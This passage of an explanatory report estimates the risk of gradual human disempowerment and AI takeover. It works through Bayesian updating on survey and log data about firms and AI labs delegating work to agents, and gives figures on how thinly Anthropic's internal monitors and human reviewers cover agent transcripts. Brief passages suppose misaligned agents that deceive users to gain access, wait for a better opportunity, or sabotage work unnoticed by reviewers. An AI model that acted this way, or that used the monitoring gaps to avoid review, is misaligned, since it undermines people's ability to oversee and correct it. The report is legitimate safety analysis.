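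The 32% depends heavily on the 0.1 assigned to correctable delegation. If reviewers commonly stop catching errors in companies that later fix the problem, 0.3 might be a better estimate, and the probability of disempowerment would rise only to 19.5%. Nobody has measured this likelihood for the economy as a whole, so the exact result means little. The difference between the two observations is more robust because it doesn't depend on precise numbers. Many harmless futures contain a lot of AI agents, and fewer contain a lot of reviewers who have stopped catching errors.

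The updated estimate also depends on the starting one. Suppose someone begins with 50% for disempowerment and keeps the other three accounts in the same proportions. Evidence that use is rising fast would raise their estimate to 54%, and evidence that review is failing would raise it to 81%. For someone who begins with 5%, the corresponding figures are 5.8% and 18%. The two people would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but neither should change their estimate much because of the rise in use.

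### Four links in a chain

Dividing disempowerment into steps also helps. Sienicki and Sienicki do this without assigning probabilities, and argue that each step needs separate evidence.

A version with four links makes it easier to see where usage statistics fit. AI replaces people in much of the economy and the state, authority passes to it along with the work, people's ability to correct it weakens, and the loss becomes permanent. With invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links have already happened, the calculation might be:

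0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.048, or 4.8%

This can differ from the 10% in the previous example, which was the chance that the process was under way, whether or not it finished.

If new statistics make the first link certain, the total rises from 4.8% to 6%. If a different study instead raises the probability of the third link from 0.4 to 0.7, the total rises to 8.4%. In general, becoming certain that a link holds divides the total by that link's old probability. The first link was already at 0.8, so new evidence about it could raise the total by at most a quarter. The last link was at 0.3, so certainty about it would more than triple the total, but usage statistics provide very little evidence about that link.

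The links could plausibly affect one another, which would make usage statistics matter more to the estimate. If AI replaced people in five years instead of thirty, governments would have less time to write rules and companies would have less time to learn how to check agents. The second link might then rise to 0.6 and the third to 0.5, raising the total by 3 points to 9%. That increase depends on a claim about how institutions cope with speed, which needs separate evidence.

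Multiplying probabilities can also make a danger look too small. People may estimate the last link, permanence, by how easily they could reverse things today. They should estimate it for a world in which AI already holds the authority and people have trouble correcting it, where 0.3 may be far too low. The chain also describes only one route. A ministry could let AI make its decisions without dismissing any officials, and so reach the second link without much of the first.

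### Ways to misread new data

People who follow AI already expect its use to grow, and their estimates include that expectation. Suppose an expert in the Delphi study expected agents to do 60% of companies' purchasing work a year later. If the figure turns out to be 60%, the expert has learned almost nothing. If it rises from 20% to 45%, the increase is steep, but for this expert it is evidence that adoption is slower than they expected. For the same reason, it is a mistake to raise an estimate when a more capable model comes out and raise it again when companies start using it. Much of that use could be expected once people knew what the model could do.

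Readers can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each account. Five surveys might all question large American companies that volunteered to talk about AI. Treating them as five separate observations of fast-rising use would cut the probability of slow adoption in the example from 15% to less than 0.1%, even though small companies elsewhere might barely use agents. Double counting causes a larger error when the evidence is more informative. If two reports describe the same failure of human review and a reader counts them separately, the probability of disempowerment rises to 54% instead of 32%.

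Faster adoption may also mean that disempowerment would happen sooner, without making it more likely to happen at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will ever be disempowered, including a 3% chance that it will happen by 2040. If agents then spread faster than expected, that person might raise the estimate for 2040 to 6% and leave the overall estimate at 10%. This is one reason not to compare a Delphi estimate for 2030 directly with Critch's estimate for 2050.

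Speed could also raise or lower the eventual probability. Faster change would give people less time to repair institutions, but it might also make them more likely to resist early, as Jedlička expects.

The last mistake is to count only bad news. Anyone who would raise their estimate on learning that AI was gaining authority and reviewers were missing its errors must lower it on learning that this wasn't happening. In the example, the good news would lower the probability of disempowerment from 10% to about 5%. The bad news would change it more, raising it to 32%, because the bad news had a probability of only about 19%. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each result was, must equal the original 10%, so someone who can predict that the next study will raise their estimate should raise it now.

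By the same calculation, figures on agent use can lower the estimated risk of disempowerment more than they can raise it. A fast rise in use adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimate, but without a fast rise the estimate would have fallen by 5.5 points, to 4.5%.

If no company has tested its reviewers, the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that they are doing well. If supporters of the theory of gradual disempowerment say that its early stages would look like progress, then the success of AI services isn't evidence for or against the theory.

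### Why takeover risk moves differently

Statistics about AI use, such as the number of accounts departments that use agents, play little part in arguments about takeover. For example, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that AI capable of doing so is practically possible by then, that people will build it if they can, because of incentives and failures of coordination, and that making such systems safe looks like a hard technical problem.

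The outcome of an AI takeover may resemble that of gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three ways in which, according to Bales (2024), a takeover could disempower people: AI systems might dominate them, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The third could result from either a takeover or gradual disempowerment, so the evidence for each danger has to concern how the world would reach that outcome.

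Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a powerful AI system is misaligned enough to try to take over, a 50% chance that it could then get access to enough money, servers and equipment, and a 30% chance that people would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 3% risk of takeover. If statistics show that companies now routinely give agents payment rights and administrator passwords, the second number might rise to 80% and the overall risk to 4.8%.

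The first number would stay at 20%, because ten million correctly placed orders are little evidence of what an agent would do if it had a real chance to gain power. Someone who puts the probability of this kind of misalignment at only 1% should raise their total from 0.15% to 0.24%. The relative increase is the same, but the absolute increase is only 0.09 percentage points. A firm belief that AI systems will do what their users want is therefore a good reason not to worry much about takeover as agents spread. It is a weaker reason not to worry about gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen even with obedient systems.

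Widespread use provides some evidence about misalignment, because it creates more opportunities for people to see something go wrong. A confirmed case of an agent deceiving its user to gain access would be a reason to raise the estimated probability of misalignment. A clean record is weaker evidence against misalignment, because a misaligned system that was waiting for a better opportunity would also have a clean record.

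Failures of human review affect both dangers more directly. Reviewers who miss ordinary mistakes would probably also miss deliberate sabotage. If this raised the chance that people fail to stop a takeover from 30% to 50%, the overall chance of a takeover would rise from 3% to 5%, even if agents' access stayed the same.

A higher estimate of takeover also leaves less probability for the gradual route if the two are mutually exclusive, as they are in Critch's figures. If he raised his 35% for an early loss of control to 45% and kept the same odds of gradual extinction in the remaining futures, his 50% for gradual extinction would fall to about 42%. His total for the two would still rise, from 85% to about 87%.

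## How many firms use AI agents, and what do they let them do?

About a quarter of US businesses told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they had recently used AI. It's harder to say how many of them use agents, because the main official figures in the US, the EU and the UK don't separate agents from other kinds of AI. Consultancies, software companies and trade publications have surveyed what firms let agents do, but the results seem to contradict one another. In one survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve major business decisions, while in another, hardly any let an agent do more than look things up.

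### Official statistics

The largest official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming and questions a sixth of them every two weeks in rotation. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the results, shows the share of businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 25.0% in those to 1 November 2026. Use varies a lot by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the May rate at about 40% for the information sector and 14% for retail.

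Comparisons over a longer period are risky because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", which also covers drafting emails. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) plots both versions. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Joining the two series would make AI use in large firms appear to have more than doubled in five months. Under the new wording, the share answering yes rose from about 30% to about 40% between February and October.

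The second change came in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The overall share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name has had no obvious effect so far.

Every version of the question includes agents only as examples of AI. The current list includes "virtual SI agents for customer service". A business would answer "yes" whether its agent settles complaints or its owner uses a chatbot to write adverts, and the question doesn't cover what the AI may do without approval.

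The Bureau added a longer set of questions from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those contacted, so the results could overstate AI use if AI users were more willing than others to reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, so that larger employers count for more, the figure was 32%. The weighted figure better reflects how far AI has spread through the economy, although it counts all of a firm's employees even if only one department uses AI.

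Most of these firms used AI narrowly. 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. AI had led to job cuts in 2% of firms. This is evidence that adoption had replaced few people by early 2026, which matters for the first step towards disempowerment. But firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it were more likely to report cuts.

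In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of businesses with at least 10 employees using AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. Its results list large language models (18% of businesses), visual content creation (16%), machine learning for data and for images, and robotics, but not agents. Only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively. In the EU, 20% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language. The headline figures don't show what businesses let AI do either.

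These increases are large, but businesses expected the recent one in the US. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which just over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. People who had already factored those plans into their estimate of the risk therefore had little reason to change it.

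### Who checks the output?

One official survey did ask about human review. The UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* in October, based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026) summarises the main results. Among firms with at least five employees, AI use doubled in a year from 16% to 32%. Of the firms using it, 81% reported at least some human input or checking of outputs, down from 84%. Under 1% of large firms reported no checking, compared with 8% of those with 50 to 249 employees.

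The fall from 84% to 81% is weak evidence that review is getting worse. If about a third of the interviews were with firms that use AI, the margin of error on the 81% alone is more than two percentage points. Growth in adoption matters more. The share of all firms that used AI without reporting any checking rose from about 2.6% in 2025 (16% of 16%) to about 6% in 2026 (19% of 32%), even though the average user's habits barely changed. Some of these firms may not have known the answer.

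"At least some" checking could also mean anything from a manager reading every letter before it goes out to one glancing at one in a hundred. The interviewers spoke to 50 of the businesses again at greater length, and Saxton notes that most of those using AI had no written policy on it. They said that the human user was responsible for mistakes, but people can accept responsibility for an output without examining it.

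### Why other counts are higher

Three other counts put AI use well above the official figures. One comes from Ramp, a financial technology company that can see when its customers pay for AI. Another comes from an academic survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), and the third from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains what the Ramp and McKinsey figures measure.

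| Source | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US employers of all sizes | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| ONS | UK businesses with at least 10 employees | Use of at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Ramp's index | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
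| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the gap comes from which firms were sampled. Large firms have more departments, and a firm can answer "yes" if only one of them uses AI. Ramp's customers aren't typical either, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as covering "more than half of all businesses".

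Firms that use AI may also use it only lightly. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, though the executives expect it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

The official figures may understate how many firms use AI. The ONS found that 55% of employed people in Great Britain use AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses report using it. Some of the gap arises because the first figure includes people who use AI to study, and because a large firm counts as one business however many people it employs. But employees also use AI tools on their own initiative. If managers don't know what their staff are using, low reported adoption is a less reliable limit on how much influence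 organisations could have lost to their own AI.

### What agents may do

Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" describes how widely a firm uses agents, so an agent that thousands of employees use could still need approval for everything it does.

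Survey results vary more on what firms let agents do. In December 2026 the consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics reported that 41% of surveyed organisations let agents make or approve major business decisions. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May survey in which every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. No company fully allowed an agent to act on its own. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports August survey results from the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, 56% either let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review or were working towards allowing this within a year.

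Vague wording can explain much of the disagreement. A "major business decision" could mean changing next week's prices or buying a competitor, and each respondent has to decide which meaning to use. "Make or approve" also combines two powers. An agent that approves a refund proposed by a person acts as a check on that person, but one that both proposes and grants the refund has replaced them.

Other surveys show that the share falls as the wording gets stricter. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers surveyed for the software company SAS said agents play some decision-making role in their organisation, which could include sorting emails. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, and only 10% let agents make decisions in several business functions without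 a person's agreement, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav (2026). In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Fortune, 2025).

These surveys had different respondents, and the last is more than a year old, so the exact gaps between 90%, 41%, 10% and 6% mean little. But the order is what we would expect if many firms let agents make small decisions and few let them make important ones.

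VentureBeat's 56% includes organisations that only plan to let agents deploy changes without human validation. Of all 140 respondents in August, 27% said their organisation already let some low-risk agents do this, 20% were building towards it, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% had no autonomous agents and 2% were unsure. Leaving out the organisations without agents raises the 27% to 32% and the 20% to 24%, which add up to the 56%. The 32% is the relevant number for how much unsupervised delegation exists, and it covers only specific low-risk agents or changes.

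In July the combined figure was 75%. The change in who responded can't explain the fall by August. Final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% of respondents to 53%, and in July they were more permissive than the rest, so having more of them should have raised the combined figure. Among decision-makers alone, it fell from 88% to 61%. Among organisations with agents, the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

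Even so, it is hard to believe that so many companies changed course within a month. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers from its readers and panel members each time, and the groups could have differed in more than job titles. The drop is some evidence that VentureBeat's audience grew more cautious, but little evidence about firms in general.

The PYMNTS survey has the clearest wording but covers only 60 technology executives, all at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. If they were spread evenly over the three sectors, the 5% of retailers that let agents carry out actions with human approval would be a single company. PYMNTS also describes the same figure both as a practice (firms "limit" agents to look-up access) and as a preference (firms "would grant" only that access). Still, the wholesale firms used AI in 35 of the survey's 75 tasks, including writing contracts,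 while giving agents no power to act.

The answers also come from organisations with more experience of AI than most. The Census Bureau puts the share of US businesses that use AI at 25%. If EY's respondents were typical of those businesses, which is a generous assumption, EY's 41% would be about 10% of all US businesses, even on the loosest reading of "major".

Many of the companies behind these surveys sell AI or advice about it. EY, McKinsey and Tata Consultancy Services advise companies on AI, SAS sells AI software, and Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato sponsored the Harvard survey. They can gain from figures that make agents look widespread, because companies that feel left behind may buy. They can also gain from figures that make agents look dangerous, because companies then want better controls. EY's release includes both kinds of figures. Alongside the 41%, it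 reports that in the past year 99% of organisations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent that needed intervention or repair, and that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report larger savings.

The 99% would include trivial errors that somebody fixed in a minute, and it counts only problems that somebody noticed. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This is a reason for caution about replacing human approval with automated tests, although the survey doesn't show that human reviewers would have caught the same faults.

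### Money and suppliers

Kulveit and colleagues wanted somebody to measure how much AI systems spend without supervision. For firms, the most direct figure would be the value of the purchases that agents make without anyone's approval, but none of these surveys reports it. Ramp's index records what firms pay for AI, which is easy to confuse with spending by AI agents.

Indirect evidence suggests that agents rarely chose suppliers by themselves in early 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that sourcing, which deals with suppliers, was among the business functions least likely to use AI of any kind. Nearly all of the PYMNTS firms limited agents to look-up access, which lets an agent compare suppliers but not place an order. Every wholesaler in the survey set this limit, even though buying goods is much of a wholesaler's business. But wholesalers were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous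 AI as their goal for the next five years, so they may later loosen the limit.

Consumers seem less cautious. In a separate survey of the public, EY (2026) found that 16% of people had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention in the past six months. About 10% had used agents to buy products, and 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay for it. This result can't be carried over to companies, because a household risks little by letting an agent reorder coffee, while a company's purchase may have to pass through budgets, contracts and auditors.

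Even a direct measure would need to record spending limits. The company in the earlier invoice example let its agent pay anything under €5,000. Companies with limits of €50 and €5 million would give the same answer if they were asked in a survey only whether their agents may pay without approval.

### What this leaves unmeasured

Statistics on AI tend to mix five things, of which these surveys measure adoption best. The official ones have large samples and repeat the same question often enough to show a trend, as long as the wording stays the same. These surveys provide much less information about delegation. Two thirds of the US firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks, which suggests that delegation was limited in early 2026, but this finding doesn't distinguish agents from chatbots.

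The UK government survey shows whether any human review takes place, and VentureBeat's shows whether some firms skip it for certain software changes. Neither shows how carefully people check or how many errors they catch. The SAS survey suggests that some reviewers do more than click "approve", though it doesn't show how often they override an AI's decision. When respondents gave reasons for overriding one, they cited a poor explanation more than twice as often as a wrong answer.

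The EY and PYMNTS surveys measure formal authority, meaning what a company permits its agents to do. Real authority could be very different. In the invoice example, it passed to the agent during the rush even though the agent's permissions didn't change. A firm that only lets its agents look things up would give the same survey answers before and after such a shift. The low PYMNTS figures are therefore reassuring about unsupervised action, but they are much weaker evidence that people still decide for themselves.

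The surveys contain almost no data on whether companies could give the work back to people. The closest result is from the Tata Consultancy Services survey, in which 90% of executives said that being able to work with different AI models and providers mattered to their investment decisions. Only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan for keeping operations running if they changed provider. Such a plan would help a company replace one AI with another, but it wouldn't show whether the company still had people who could do the work.

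## How much of software engineering and AI research is delegated, and who still decides?

In software engineering, AI agents now make most decisions about how to do a task, but people still make most decisions about what to do. Delegation has gone further at the leading AI companies, where agents write most of the code and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. The companies say people still choose research directions and decide what to release.

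The evidence on software engineering and AI research is more direct than the surveys of firms, because AI companies can examine logs of what agents did and how users responded, while surveys only record what managers believe agents may do. But most of the logs belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and choose which results to publish.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command, but users can turn these requests off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned them off in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by the time users had reached 750 sessions.

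Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they weren't simply becoming careless. New users stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms introduced earlier, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

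This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of control than they appear. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of them. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help to carry on alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they gave the agent context or corrections in about 3% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since those the agent disappointed may have given up long before. And interruptions don't show how many problems went unnoticed.

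Manual approval may not involve much more scrutiny. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. The rate could be that high because most requests were sensible, or because many people approved requests without reading them.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This keeps a person involved, but the agent draws up the options, which is one way real authority can pass to it.

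### Deployment overhang

The agent's median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic argues that its models could have handled more independence than people gave them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

Two observations support the idea. First, the longest turns lengthened steadily, even across model releases. If the models' abilities had been the main limit, each release should have produced a jump. Second, among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

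A third comparison sets turns of 45 minutes against an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent might finish five hours of human work in 45 minutes, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a large overhang.

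If there is an overhang, some of the human control in these figures may rest on habit and default settings, and delegation could increase quickly without any new model. A software company that changed its default from manual to automatic approval could affect many sessions within a day. If the gap exists because people deliberately hold back work they want to check, it would last longer. The logs don't show whether habit or choice explains it. Either way, anyone who accepted the argument in February should have expected delegation to rise afterwards, so later increases should change their estimate of the risk less than an unexpected rise would.

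### A million actions

To look beyond coding, the same study sampled 998,481 actions from Anthropic's API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software. Claude classified each action. For 80% of actions, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and for 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

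By these figures, about 270,000 actions showed no sign of a person and about 8,000 were irreversible. The most useful number for assessing unsupervised delegation would be how many irreversible actions involved nobody. Based on these totals, it could be anywhere from none to all 8,000.

The 73% figure could be too high or too low. Claude saw each action in isolation, so it may have missed a person reviewing the result later. It may also have counted signs of human involvement that amounted to little. Jobs with many small steps count for more than short ones, which partly explains why software engineering made up nearly half the sample. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests or simulations.

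People were less involved in more complex tasks. A person appeared to take part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who delegate more. Average involvement can therefore be high even when supervision is weak on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

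The 0.8% figure also covers only individual actions. A company could undo any one of an agent's 10,000 edits to a program and still be unable to maintain the program without that agent.

In September 2025, Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through the API followed automation patterns, often "full task delegation". This figure and the later 73% can both be true, because the earlier analysis looked at how much of the task a business handed over, while the later one looked at whether a person appeared anywhere in the process. A publisher might delegate the whole translation of a manual and still have an editor read it.

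### What to build and how to build it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring who decides. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

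On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Most users had therefore delegated much of the work but still chose most of the goals, as people would in a world of correctable delegation. Stanford researchers found a similar pattern in Claude conversations more generally. According to a news report on Webull, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of the conversations and usually adapted Claude's answers rather than using them word for word.

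These averages count trivial and important decisions equally. Suppose a clinic's manager asks Claude Code for an online booking system and specifies what patients should be able to do with it. Claude decides how long the system keeps the details of people who cancel. The study might count this as an execution decision, although patients could care about it more than about anything the manager specified. It might also credit the user with a planning decision when the user picked the first of three plans Claude proposed.

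The results on expertise are some of the best evidence that people can delegate more without losing influence. Experts in the subject of a task delegated more of it. The agent took about 12 actions and produced 3,200 words of output per instruction from an expert, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Sessions run by people rated intermediate or higher also ended in verified success more often, 28% to 33% of the time compared with 15% for novices. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than knowledge of programming, so an accountant who knew which rules a script had to enforce could direct the agent well.

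Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured expertise. A model rated users on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and whether they tended to correct Claude, so people who exercised control were more likely to count as experts. The link between expertise and success is harder to explain away, because the researchers compared sessions of similar value and type. It suggests that people's influence over agents depends on knowledge they may stop acquiring if agents do the work. However, people needed only a working grasp, not deep mastery, to get most of the benefit.

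The study's largest gap is that it covers only interactive use, in which a person gives instructions during the session. Anthropic describes non-interactive use, such as when another program starts the agent, as "a substantial share of activity". Nobody has measured who decides in such use, but people probably make a smaller share of the decisions. To take invented figures, if non-interactive use accounted for half of all planning decisions and people made 20% of those, their overall share would fall from 70% to 45%.

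The mix of work also changed. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and running it, rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing together roughly doubled, to about 20%. In a separate June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that sessions increasingly consist of long-running agent tasks, which chat transcripts no longer fully capture. The methods that can show who decided what therefore work least well on these tasks, even as they become more common.

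### Evidence from outside the logs

Public code gives some idea of how far agents have spread beyond keen users. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That is 4.5% of all public commits there. Agents from other companies would add to that share. Most businesses keep their code private, so the share for software as a whole could be very different. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone read the code before publishing it.

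Counts of code can make delegation look more important than it is. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People may be using agents for tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

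Even the lower estimates may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the new survey replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR also asked what permissions people gave their agents and how they reviewed the results. Those answers would be better evidence about control than any productivity estimate, but METR hadn't analysed them when it published the survey.

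### Work, review and decisions at AI companies

Delegation has gone furthest in companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour, describes how these companies are passing their own research to agents. It distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, which a company can hand over at different speeds. The "handoff" is complete when agents develop their successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

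| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work | AI writes over 90% of the code added to the company's codebase and leads 26% of research and development | Agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation |
| Safety review of agents' activity | People read about 50 transcripts a week | People receive 0.001% to 0.01% of agents' coding sessions for review |
| Decisions | People set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions | People set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems |

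The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did.

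The ratings run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close direction and people put the parts together. It "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In August, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, including 26% that it led, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

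AI had led less than 1% of the work in February. Such a steep rise may partly reflect where the boundaries between the scale's levels fall. In August, about two thirds of the work was still at the "collaborates" level, one step below "leads". If many tasks are just below a boundary, a modest improvement in the agents can move many of them across it at once.

We also don't know how accurate the ratings are. A model that works from documents would miss a conversation in which two researchers settled the approach, so it could overstate AI's role. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, partly so that they can monitor these measures.

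The share of code is a worse guide to research than the 26% figure. In a discussion of an analysis giving the personal view of METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant said they could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. If non-coding work takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can substitute for it, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

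OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 to 1, which means that agents contribute 85% of all workdays, has a similar weakness because it includes some days spent on failed attempts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November figures, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

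Researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they began giving agents much harder tasks, the success rate might fall even as they delegated more. At a success rate of 46%, people still have to recognise and deal with the 54% of tasks that fail, which gives them a practical reason to stay involved. That reason will weaken as the agents improve.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic monitors its internal agents in two ways. One system screens each action before the agent carries it out. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August this system blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. AI models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them.

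Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the share that the system flags, which is one to two in every thousand:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million a week

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that many ran day and night, they would work about five million hours a week. Fifty transcripts of average length would cover between two and a half and five of those hours, so people would be reading between one hour in a million and one in two million. Even among the flagged transcripts, they read only one in 2,000.

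The 50 transcripts are the ones that reach human safety reviewers. The count excludes code that an engineer reads before using it and implausible results that a researcher rejects, so we can't conclude from it that people see only a millionth of what the agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues define review broadly enough to include quality checks, but acknowledge that most of the public data concerns monitoring. Their statement that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity "or less" is therefore better supported for safety monitoring than for review in general.

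Ordinary code review also seems to be moving to AI. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic, where human review had become a bottleneck. People can still read these changes, but Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". People would then keep formal authority over the code but have less real authority over it.

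Nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week, so reading only a tiny share isn't in itself a sign of neglect. Filters choose the 50 that people read. If the filters work well, these are the most worrying cases, and one clear case may be enough to reveal a wider problem.

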